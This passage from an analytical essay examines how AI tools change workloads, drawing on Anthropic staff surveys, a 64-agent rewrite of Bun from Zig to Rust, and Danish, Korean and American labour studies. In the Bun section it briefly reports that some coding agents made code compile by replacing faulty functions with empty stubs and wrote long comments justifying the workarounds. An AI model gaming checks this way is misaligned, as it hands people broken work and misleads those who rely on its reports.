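| Difficulty of the task, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

People typed a third fewer messages per session in August than in February while giving Claude harder tasks, which is some evidence of reduced effort. But Anthropic's sample of transcripts doesn't show how many sessions there were. An engineer who started over 50% more sessions in August would have typed more messages in total.

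There is better evidence that some of the work became more pleasant. Staff said that 44% of their work with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One said that Claude made it much easier to start on a problem, and "therefore I'm willing to tackle so many additional things".

Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more code changes per engineer per day when they adopted Claude Code. If each change still needs as much human review, a team that used to spend six hours a week on review would now spend ten. Smaller changes or automated review would reduce the review time.

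Anthropic acknowledges that staff were rating their own employer's product and that their answers were not anonymous. Its *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name. The survey records people's AI use a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points, so the 28% is only approximate. Keen users were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic also points out that experienced developers in a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The 50% could therefore be too high for August 2025, although agents have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to today's gains.

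### Working outside one's specialism

Many of Anthropic's staff used Claude for work they would once have left to a specialist. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces, and researchers made their own data visualisations. One engineer's interface surprised the company's designers, who asked, "wait, you did this?" Non-technical employees used Claude Code mostly for debugging, such as troubleshooting network problems.

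In Sassone's offices, this kind of role expansion wasted money because senior people did slow, routine work that an assistant could have done for less. At Anthropic, it sometimes removed work altogether. One engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and making revisions used to take a couple of weeks, but with Claude it became a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues there to give feedback. When one person can do the whole job, nobody has to explain it to the next person or wait until that person is free.

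People are worst at checking work they could not have done themselves. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior would propose, and said that only an experienced engineer would have seen the problem. Some staff therefore used Claude only for subjects they already understood, while others used it mainly for peripheral tasks that they knew little about but expected to be simple.

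Anthropic calls a related problem the "paradox of supervision". An engineer needs coding skill to supervise Claude, but may lose that skill by letting Claude do the coding. A few engineers solved some problems by hand to stay in practice. Employers are unlikely to schedule this extra work, and it would be easy to drop in a busy week. Other engineers thought the worry was overdone, because they were learning faster than before or did not expect to need the old skills again.

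Colleagues also asked one another fewer questions. One employee now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often. This must have spared senior people many interruptions. But if those conversations were the most sociable part of someone's afternoon, the workday may not feel any lighter without them.

### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026, one engineer did a team's work by using AI agents to rewrite Bun, a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and its team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rules out many of these faults before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated the whole program in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

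He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two more looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the code, not the translating agent's reasoning.

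When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions and left the code to them. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing the same files began to interfere with one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, some agents got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

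At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines. At one line a second, reading them all would take 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in the 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but for the rest he relied on the reviewing agents and on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Few programs have tests that thorough, and few engineers know a program as well as Sumner, who wrote the first version of Bun.

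Using AI to rewrite Bun increased the human work spent on rewriting it from nothing to 11 days and whatever followed, because the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but he adds, "We never would've done that." The team could not stop fixing bugs and adding features for that long, so the estimate doesn't show that AI replaced three people. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed, and people now review the repairs that Claude proposes when automated tests find new bugs.

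A company that had already budgeted three salaries for a rewrite could have used the same tools to cut those jobs or move the engineers to other work. The agents' work on Bun would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which is a lot for a small firm but probably much less than three experienced engineers cost for a year.

The speed of Bun's rewrite also avoided some of the work that slow rewrites create. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a nine-month rewrite can stretch past two years because, while one group translates the old program, others keep adding features that the translators then have to add as well. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left much less time for this to happen.

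None of this shows how hard Sumner worked. He writes that he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days but does not report his hours. The project's log doesn't measure them either, because it shows almost continuous activity, including 196 changes between three and four in the morning on 6 May, when he may well have been asleep. Even if the project was exhausting, it could have left him with an easier job, since he had been tired of going to bed worrying about crashes in Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet public. His account is good evidence of what one expert could do in May 2026, but weak evidence about an ordinary engineer's week.

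### Why faster ideas make a longer queue

Sumner could test each new version of Bun automatically. Many scientists can't test an idea that way, so when AI saves them time on one stage of their work, a slower stage tends to hold them up. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of it back into research. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

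The seven hours are an average for only those researchers who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The average for all 637 respondents is therefore probably lower. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts, because Codreanu and colleagues recruited it through online panels.

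Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a month and AI helps its scientists produce 25. The backlog grows by five a month and reaches 60 after a year, which is three months' worth of testing. A long queue can form even when the scientists produce fewer hypotheses than the laboratory can test, because hypotheses arrive in bursts and some tests overrun. In the simplest model from queueing theory, hypotheses arrive at random, test times vary at random, and the laboratory runs one test at a time. The average number of hypotheses waiting is then r²/(1 − r), where r is the share of the laboratory's capacity in use.

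| New hypotheses a month | Share of capacity in use | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 18 | 90% | 8.1 |
| 19 | 95% | 18 |

Increasing the number of hypotheses from 10 to 16 adds fewer than three to the queue, but increasing it from 18 to 19 adds ten. The backlog at an already busy laboratory can therefore jump after a modest gain in the speed of thinking.

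About 44% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. These stages are much harder to speed up. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to confirm what a protein does has to make it and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

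A longer backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't necessarily mean harder work, since they take no effort while they wait. But someone has to decide which ones to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. With Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents that debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. If the head of a laboratory responds to the backlog by demanding more tests, the extra work falls on the people at the bench, who may have saved no time.

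Scientists also spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. It isn't clear whether the seven-hour average already subtracts checking time.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic users instead of asking scientists what they did. The scientists followed up on the answer after about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a correction, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. This figure leaves out any checking outside the chat, such as reading the original paper or rerunning an analysis, so the real burden is higher by an unknown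 amount. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is its paid contractor.

A tired scientist could easily check AI output less carefully, and has reason to. Celik and Bashir M. (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, warn that AI produces hypotheses, code and interpretations faster than an expert can evaluate them, and that researchers may come to feel they understand more than they do. A scientist who overestimates their understanding in this way might report saving a lot of time and having a comfortable workload, while leaving errors for a reviewer to find.

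### Two papers a month

Researchers in many fields post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate for authors who use AI.

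Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI, which makes some aspects of research faster and easier. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers.

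If a moderator needs three minutes for each paper, which is only a guess, screening took about 1,000 hours in September 2024 and 2,000 in September 2026. Researchers saved time by writing faster, but moderators had to spend the extra 1,000 hours screening. Unlike the engineers who reviewed their colleagues' AI-written code at the company of 200, these moderators were unpaid volunteers.

The limit did not reduce total submissions in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit does not restrict how many people can submit, and most researchers presumably never wrote three papers a month anyway.

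Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author can use up a month's allowance without posting anything. Avasthi has a point, since the rule restricts a productive scientist as much as someone who posts rubbish. But somebody has to tell the two apart, and until software can do it reliably, every extra paper takes a few minutes of a volunteer's time.

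Conferences have the same problem. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, received a record number of papers for its latest round, and authors complained that some rejections were arbitrary. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that the organisers said they had to cull some papers after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work. Many people who submit to such conferences also review for them, so a researcher who saves a day by writing a paper with AI may spend part of it reviewing papers that others wrote with AI.

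## Danish and Korean workers: where the saved time went

Many of the accountants, engineers and scientists in the studies above took up AI tools early or work for a company that sells them. Large surveys in Denmark and South Korea are a better guide to what ordinary workers do with the time a chatbot saves them. In both countries, users saved only 3% to 4% of their working time. Most Danes who saved time said they would spend it on other tasks, while the economists who ran the Korean survey concluded that workers there mostly used it to rest.

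### Comparing chatbot users with non-users in Denmark

In November 2024, Denmark's national statistics office sent a questionnaire to 115,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. Humlum and Vestergaard matched their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

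Only about one in five people replied, so AI enthusiasts could have skewed the results. To check for this, the researchers entered everyone who replied in a prize draw and varied the prize at random, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes brought in more replies, but the groups offered them reported about as much chatbot use as the others. Enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't seem to have greatly affected who answered.

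Chatbot users earned more than non-users in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not. These users already earned more before ChatGPT, so the gap isn't evidence that chatbots raised their pay.

Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap like this one. Suppose users' average pay rises from 109 to 115.5 while non-users' pay rises from 100 to 106. Users still earn 9% more, but both groups' pay has risen 6%, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The estimate is (U₂ − U₁) − (N₂ − N₁), where U and N are the average logarithms of users' and non-users' pay, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Humlum and Vestergaard's full model makes this comparison for every month, within each occupation, and adjusts for age, gender and experience. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before November 2022, so the main estimates also subtract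 that earlier trend.

The method assumes that without chatbots, the pay of users and non-users would have kept changing in parallel. It also can't detect effects that are the same for both groups. If chatbots had cut the pay of every accountant in Denmark by 5%, the estimated effect would be zero. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings.

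### New tasks for some, other tasks for most

Among surveyed users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, supply one or provide training, about 12% said chatbots had increased their workload. About 8% had new kinds of tasks and 5% had more of their existing tasks. Where employers had taken at least one of these steps, roughly 17% of users had new tasks.

This is role expansion. It was more common where employers pushed the tools, but it still affected a minority. Most users reported no increase in workload, though the questionnaire had no option for reporting a decrease.

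About 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Another 26%, approximately, involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing a law firm's policy on AI. Some of that work will end once the policy is written, but checking continues as long as people use the output. Depending on the occupation, between 9% and 47% of the new tasks had no direct link to AI. For example, some people were meeting customers or had taken over other duties because they had time to spare. These cases most closely resemble what happened to accountants after VisiCalc.

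Chatbots also created work for people who didn't use them. About 4% of non-users reported extra work, as did 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because they had to deal with their students' use of AI. Like the engineers who had to review product managers' AI-written code, these workers had more to do because other people used AI, so comparing users with non-users measures the effect of chatbots less accurately.

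The best-known Danish figure is that, among users who said chatbots had saved them time, 85% moved that time to other tasks. They could choose more than one answer.

| Occupation | Average time saved by users | Other tasks | More of the same tasks | More breaks | More leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 1.6% | 82% | 29% | 7% | 3% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% | 8% |
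| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 7% | 6% |

Workers can spend more time on other tasks without their jobs widening. An accountant who drafts emails faster and spends the extra time on a client's tax return still does the same set of tasks. Only the new tasks that 8% to 17% of users reported are evidence of role expansion. The much larger group seems to have shifted time among tasks they already had.

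The question also asked about intentions, beginning "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to" and then listing the options. Someone who expects to catch up on client files may read the news instead, and "spend more time on other tasks" is an easier answer to give in a survey about work than "take more breaks". So the 85% is good evidence of what Danish workers thought they would do, but weaker evidence of what they did.

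### How 25 minutes a day becomes 3% of working time

The average saving is calculated from two survey questions, which asked workers how often they used chatbots and how much time they saved on the days they used them. Workers chose a range for the time saved, and the researchers converted each range to minutes: 7.5 for less than 15 minutes, 37.5 for 15 to 60 minutes, and 90 for more than an hour. If a worker uses a chatbot once every d working days and saves m minutes each time, the average share of an eight-hour day saved is m/(480d).

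An accountant who uses a chatbot once a week and saves between 15 minutes and an hour each time saves about 1.6% of working time, based on the midpoint of 37.5 minutes and a 40-hour week. A colleague who saves as much every day would save 7.8%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that users saved an average of 25 minutes on the days they used a chatbot. The typical user did so only every third or fourth day, so the average saving was 2.8% of working time.

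This number is rough because nobody timed the work, and the bands count someone who saved four hours in a day as having saved 90 minutes. Danish accountants' 1.6% comes to about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, far less than the roughly 3.4 hours that Choi and Xie's figures imply for data entry alone. The Danish accountants mostly used general chatbots, so their figure is probably the better guide to the whole profession at that time, while the American figure is probably the better guide to what specialised software could do for keen users.

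### No detectable change in pay or paid hours

Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on users' earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The average user saved about 72 minutes a week, so users can't have cut their paid hours by the full amount they saved. They could have worked half an hour less each week without the study detecting it.

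The result was the same for daily users, for people who saved more than an hour per day of use, and for those with new AI-related tasks. The effect was not statistically significant in any single occupation, though the estimates for accountants or clerks alone are much less precise. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also employed people for about the same total hours as they would have otherwise. There was no sign of the spreadsheet pattern, but two years may be too short for it to appear.

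### Unpaid evenings don't reach the records

Statistics Denmark counts an hour as paid if the employer has paid wages for it or a salary covers it. Employers report these hours along with pay. If a salaried accountant started answering emails at ten at night and worked five more hours a week, the Danish register would probably show no change.

The Danish engineers' union IDA prints a sample payslip in *Understand your payslip*. It lists 160.33 hours for the month, which works out at 37 hours a week, and 641.32 hours for the year to date. The year-to-date figure is exactly four times the monthly one, even though months differ in their number of working days, because the payslip records contracted hours rather than hours worked. Other Danish payslips may work differently, but many salaried employees' recorded hours would stay the same however much they worked in the evenings.

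Statistics Denmark has a broader measure in its national accounts, where it counts the hours people actually worked, including unpaid overtime but not paid holidays. But it accounts for unpaid overtime partly by adding a supplement to the totals, so this measure can't show whether chatbot users work more evenings than colleagues who don't use chatbots.

The register can show paid overtime, a move to part-time work or the loss of a job, but not a faster pace or an extra half-hour of rest. Suppose three clerks each save an hour a week. One processes more invoices, one reads the newspaper, and the third takes on so many extra duties that she has to finish them at home. If all three are on a fixed salary, their recorded hours are identical.

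For this reason, the null result on hours is weak evidence against work intensification. It suggests that AI had not led employers to pay for many more or many fewer hours. Time diaries and computer activity logs are more useful for measuring longer unpaid hours, and the best of those come from the United States.

The same problem affects hourly pay, which Humlum and Vestergaard calculate from paid hours. If a user's salary stays at 40,000 kroner a month while unpaid evening work adds 5% to their hours, their pay per hour worked falls by almost 5%, but the recorded hourly wage doesn't change.

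### How much of the saving reached pay

In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated wage pass-through at 3% to 7%. They asked people whether chatbots had changed their earnings and by roughly how much, then compared the answers with the time each person had saved. The pass-through rate is the slope of that relationship. It was about 7% where employers encouraged chatbot use and lower elsewhere.

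Suppose two people work at companies that encourage chatbots, and one saves 2% of her time while the other saves 12%. With a slope of 7%, the second would report a pay gain 0.7 percentage points larger. For the average user, who saved 2.8%, the same slope implies a raise of about 0.2%, or $100 a year on a salary of $50,000. But 97% of respondents said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

These percentages are uncertain. Workers reported both parts of the calculation themselves, and the official pay records weren't precise enough to confirm a slope this small, so Humlum and Vestergaard advise some caution. The rough time bands probably also make the slope too flat, because random errors in reported time savings weaken the measured link with pay.

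"Pass-through" should mean the share of a productivity gain that workers receive, but the Danish figure is a share of time savings. If workers kept half of the saved time as rest, the employer gained only half as much output, and 7% of the time savings would be 14% of the productivity gain. That would be within the usual range. Humlum and Vestergaard cite earlier research in which workers received 5% to 15% of their firm's gains, and a Swedish study in which they received 26% of gains specific to them.

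A low rate shouldn't be surprising so early. Most of these workers negotiate pay once a year, so they had at most two rounds of negotiation after ChatGPT came out. Many had also started using chatbots on their own initiative, and it is hard to ask for a raise because of a tool your manager doesn't know you use. Some may have been content with the same pay for easier work, a benefit that wouldn't appear in payroll records.

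### Young workers and people who changed occupation

As in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell after 2022 in several of the exposed Danish occupations, including software development, law and marketing. The fall was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, although it should have been if chatbots were doing the work of beginners.

Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of jobs, and possibly none of it. The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did so, so adoption could have contributed at most about 0.14 points to the overall fall.

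This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations by AI exposure, because it separates firms that used chatbots from firms that could have but didn't. It doesn't rule out one way that AI could reduce hiring. A firm might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to replace them in two years, even though it hasn't adopted chatbots yet. That firm would be in the comparison group, and its hiring freeze would make the adopters look better.

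Chatbot users did differ from non-users in one official record. They were more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022, and by the end of 2024 they worked more hours in their newest occupation, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. The link was strongest among IT support workers and, to a lesser extent, office clerks. It was absent among accountants and teachers, whose occupations take years of training to enter.

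A chatbot that explains unfamiliar software could well help someone through the first months of an IT support job. But someone new to the job also has more questions to ask a chatbot, so changing jobs may lead people to use chatbots. The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That comparison overstates the benefit of chatbots, because people often change occupation for better pay and most of the other Danes had stayed in theirs. A fairer test would compare these users with non-users who had also changed occupation.

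### Time and output in Korea

Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers between 19 May and 17 June 2025. They covered the whole workforce, including drivers and factory workers, and weighted the answers to match it. Just over half had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. The 3.8% cut in working time applies to those who had used it in the previous week. Averaged over all workers, the cut was 1.4%.

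Respondents gave their total weekly hours at work, then the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks, such as coding or driving, from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly time each took. If a coder with 40 hours of actual work saved 30 minutes a day, the saving was 2.5 hours a week, or 6.3% of those hours. Asking about each task separately probably gives better answers than asking for a single overall guess, but it still depends on people remembering how long tasks took before AI.

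About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. Around 70% of a typical user's saving came from one task. Data analysis and problem-solving became 11.8% quicker, while some tasks involving physical coordination or customer complaints took longer. People with less experience saved more time.

Each person estimated their current volume of work, counting their volume before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in volume of work was 0.008, meaning the two had almost no straight-line relationship. Adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry made no difference.

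AI users may still have produced more than before, because the correlation doesn't measure the average change in output. It would also be zero if every user had produced 10% more, regardless of how much time they had saved.

The way people report time saved causes another problem. Suppose two analysts can now write a report in 10% less time. One writes the same number of reports and works four hours less, so she reports a time saving of 10% and her output stays at 100. The other works the same hours and writes more reports, so he reports no time saving and his output rises to 111. AI has helped them equally, but the analyst who reports saving more time produces less. In a sample that also includes people with larger and smaller gains, the correlation between reported time savings and output could easily be near zero even if many workers were using AI to produce more.

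Some answers about output are also odd, with 36.1% of users saying theirs had fallen. Many attributed this to being new to the tools, which is believable for some. Others may have misunderstood the question. Someone who now leaves a fifth of the writing to AI might say their own output has gone from 100 to 80, even if the office receives as many reports as before.

### Half an hour of rest

According to Suh and Oh, workers took the gains from AI mainly as leisure on the job. The share of work time that users spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh surveyed people only once, so this figure relies on workers' own accounts of how AI had changed their use of time, rather than on a measurement from before they used it.

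Their figures suggest that rest took up less than half of the time saved. For a user who spends 40 hours a week at work and actually works for 36 of them, saving 3.8% of working time frees 82 minutes, and an extra 1.3 percentage points of rest takes up 31 of those. The other 51 minutes must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other tasks or to leaving earlier. Suh and Oh say that some time moved between tasks, but "mainly leisure" is a stronger conclusion than these numbers support.

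The reported savings are also inconsistent. Professional and administrative workers are listed as saving the most, at about 2.8% and 1.9%, yet the overall average is 3.8%. An overall average can't be higher than the highest group average, so the occupational figures must have a different base, which may include people who did not use AI that week. With a saving of 2.8%, half an hour of rest would be about half of the time saved.

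Users who saved more time reported greater job satisfaction, even when their output was the same, which fits with their enjoying the time they saved. The effect was small. On a scale from −5 to 5, satisfaction rose by 0.039 points for each 1% of time saved, so the average saving would add 0.15 points. Satisfied users may also give higher estimates of how much time AI saves them.

Suh and Oh explain the result with a model in which workers value income, rest and fulfilling tasks. An employee on a fixed salary with a fixed amount to produce earns nothing extra by producing more. When AI makes the work quicker, the sensible choice is to rest or spend longer on the enjoyable parts of the job, rather than to work more intensely.

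### Other tasks or rest?

Danish and Korean workers may have behaved more alike than the two headlines suggest. The Danish figures count people, while the Korean figure counts minutes. If 100 workers each saved an hour a week, spent 40 minutes of it on other tasks and took 20 minutes of extra rest, nearly all of them might answer "other tasks" to the Danish question, and few would mention the breaks. The Korean workers were asked separately for their hours at work and their hours of actual work, which would reveal the 20 minutes of rest.

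People also have reasons to hide rest when asked about it directly. Respondents to the Korean survey never had to say that they used AI to take longer breaks, so the Korean approach is better for finding on-the-job leisure, although its answers on output are less reliable than the Danish records on pay.

Some of the difference may still be real. Where Danish employers encouraged chatbots, workers who saved time were about three percentage points more likely to expect to do more of the same tasks, and about one point less likely to expect more leisure. The gap in leisure is small enough to be due to chance, but it is consistent with managers assigning more work when they know about the tool. Suh and Oh don't separate workers by their employers' policy on AI. If many Korean users had taken up AI on their own, their managers would have had no reason to raise quotas.

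The mix of jobs differs too. Workers in the 11 occupations covered by the Danish survey nearly always have another email to answer or lesson to plan. The Korean survey includes shop staff and machine operators, who may have to wait for the next customer or batch however quickly they finish their paperwork.

Both surveys were also done before the agents that rewrote Bun existed. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged workers to use chatbots, supplied one and provided training, only 28% of workers used one every day.

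Workers can easily keep small time savings as rest. A saving of 3% is about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, usually a few minutes at a time, and a manager can't fill those minutes by giving someone a new client. But when an AI agent does a whole afternoon's work, other people can see that the worker has free time. In Denmark, the users who saved more time were also more likely to have new tasks, which suggests that larger savings are harder to keep as rest. Some of them, though, may have saved more time because they had already been given AI-related tasks.

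## American time diaries and computer activity logs

Danish pay records would not show a salaried accountant answering emails at ten at night, but two American sources could. One is a government survey in which people account for everything they did in one day, and the other is monitoring software that logs when employees use their work computers. Researchers have used both to argue that AI lengthens the working day. They found longer working days among people who use AI or work in occupations exposed to it, but neither source gives a reliable estimate of how much AI contributed.

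### One day from each of 124,385 people

The American Time Use Survey interviews each respondent once, about the previous day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used these diaries from 2004 to 2023. They excluded the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than people who invent it, which left 124,385 respondents aged 16 to 65. They counted overtime and work at home, including unpaid evening work, but not commuting or second jobs.

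Weekly hours are each person's work hours on one day multiplied by seven, so someone who described a nine-hour Tuesday counts as working 63 hours a week, and someone who described a free Sunday as working none. The average was 35.2 hours, with a standard deviation of 30.4. Such errors largely cancel out across 124,385 people, but they can matter a lot in a sample of a few thousand.

The average also includes people who were on holiday or had recently lost their jobs, so it can rise because more people worked on the day surveyed, even if nobody's working day got longer.

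### How 9,000 patents became an exposure score

The survey doesn't ask about AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated each occupation's AI exposure. They started with about 906,000 American AI patents granted between 2000 and 2023 and kept roughly 9,000, the most cited 1% from each year. They took each occupation's list of tasks from O*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor. They then had one of OpenAI's GPT models rate, from 1 to 10, how similar each patent was to each occupation's tasks from the same year.

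An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its ratings for the past five years of patents:

E = Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the rating for patent i. The model also labelled each patent as a complement to the occupation's work (cᵢ = 1), a substitute for it (cᵢ = −1) or neither (cᵢ = 0). The sum Σ sᵢcᵢ gives the occupation's net complementarity.

For office clerks, for example, a patent on AI-written summaries of search results got a 7 and the label "complement", while one on synchronising databases automatically got an 8 and the label "substitute". Together they add 15 to the clerks' exposure and subtract 1 from their net complementarity. Management analysts score high on both measures. Bank tellers and data entry keyers have high exposure but low complementarity, and barbers and dancers are near the bottom on both.

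For most of these 20 years, the score measures exposure to something much broader than AI assistants. The influential patents include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002 and Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013. A high score doesn't show that anyone in the occupation used the invention. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain only part of the difference in actual AI use between occupations.

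### Longer weeks in exposed occupations

To study the effect of ChatGPT's arrival, Jiang and colleagues switched to a score that other economists had designed for generative AI. It measures how many of an occupation's tasks ChatGPT, or software built on it, could help people finish in less than half the time. Jiang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how hours changed from 2022 to 2023 in more and less exposed occupations.

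The table shows how many more hours a week went with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure.

| Comparison | Diaries | Extra hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023, generative AI score | 8,148 | 3.75 |
| All years, patent score | 124,059 | 2.25 |
| All years, patent score, within occupations | 124,059 | 1.15 |

The ChatGPT estimate is the largest and the least certain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours, so nearly all the extra work seems to have replaced free time.

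The 2.25-hour estimate partly reflects lasting differences between jobs. Management analysts, for example, may work longer than barbers for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing each occupation with itself over time removes these differences and cuts the estimate by about half.

Even the 1.15-hour estimate needs careful reading, because Jiang and colleagues re-ranked occupations from 1 to 100 each year. An occupation's rank rises only if its exposure grows faster than that of others. Average exposure roughly quadrupled over the period, but ranks don't reflect an increase shared by every occupation. The estimate is for an occupation that climbs 50 places, and probably few did.

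In the comparison within occupations, people gave up about 0.9 hours of leisure away from screens but kept their television and gaming time. Jiang and colleagues wrote in an October 2025 summary that the lost leisure was socialising. But in the December draft, the fall in socialising is too small to distinguish from zero, and the clearest losses are in activities such as relaxing, listening to music and travelling.

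The effect of ChatGPT appeared only in occupations where people usually worked less than 45 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI pushes people with manageable schedules towards their limits but doesn't affect those who already work long hours. But only 925 diaries came from the long-hours occupations. The confidence interval for the effect in those occupations runs from about 19 fewer hours to 15 more, so AI could have affected those workers just as much.

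### Why a faster worker might stay later

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a principal-agent model, which describes an employer (the principal) who can't directly observe how hard a worker (the agent) tries. They adapted it from a 1987 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The worker's output is

X = γa + noise

where a is effort, γ is how much each unit of effort produces, and the noise is luck, with variance σ². The employer pays α + βX, a fixed amount plus a share of the output.

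Effort costs the worker ½ka² and uncertain pay costs ½rβ²σ², where k and r measure how much the worker dislikes effort and risk. One more unit of effort earns βγ and costs ka, so the worker stops at a = βγ/k.

A larger share β makes the worker try harder, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that. The employer's best choice is β = 1/(1 + krσ²), which gives

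a = γ / [k(1 + krσ²)].

This is exact when γ is 1. For other values, σ² should be divided by γ², which doesn't change the direction of any effect.

AI can raise effort in this model by raising γ, because an analyst who produces more in an hour earns more from working an extra one. AI can also raise effort through monitoring, because software that tracks work more accurately reduces σ². Suppose γ, k and r are all 1. If better monitoring cuts σ² from 1 to 0.25, the worker's share of output rises from a half to four-fifths, and effort rises by 60%.

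Bargaining power has no effect on effort in this version, since a worker with better job offers simply gets a larger fixed payment α. To give it a role, Jiang and colleagues replace the worker's preferences with

U = [ηCᵖ + (1 − η)(1 − a)ᵖ]^(1/p) − ½r Var(C)

where C is pay, 1 − a is leisure, η is the weight on pay, and p sets how easily more pay makes up for less leisure. If p is negative, people enjoy their money more when they have time to spend it, and a worker who becomes better off takes some of the gain as free time. Weak bargaining power therefore doesn't lengthen the week by itself. It denies workers the gains that would have led them to shorten it.

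The model doesn't distinguish longer hours from harder work. Jiang and colleagues treat *a* as hours because the diaries record hours. If monitoring made people skip their pauses but still go home at the usual time, their work would intensify, but this study would not detect it.

### Testing the three explanations

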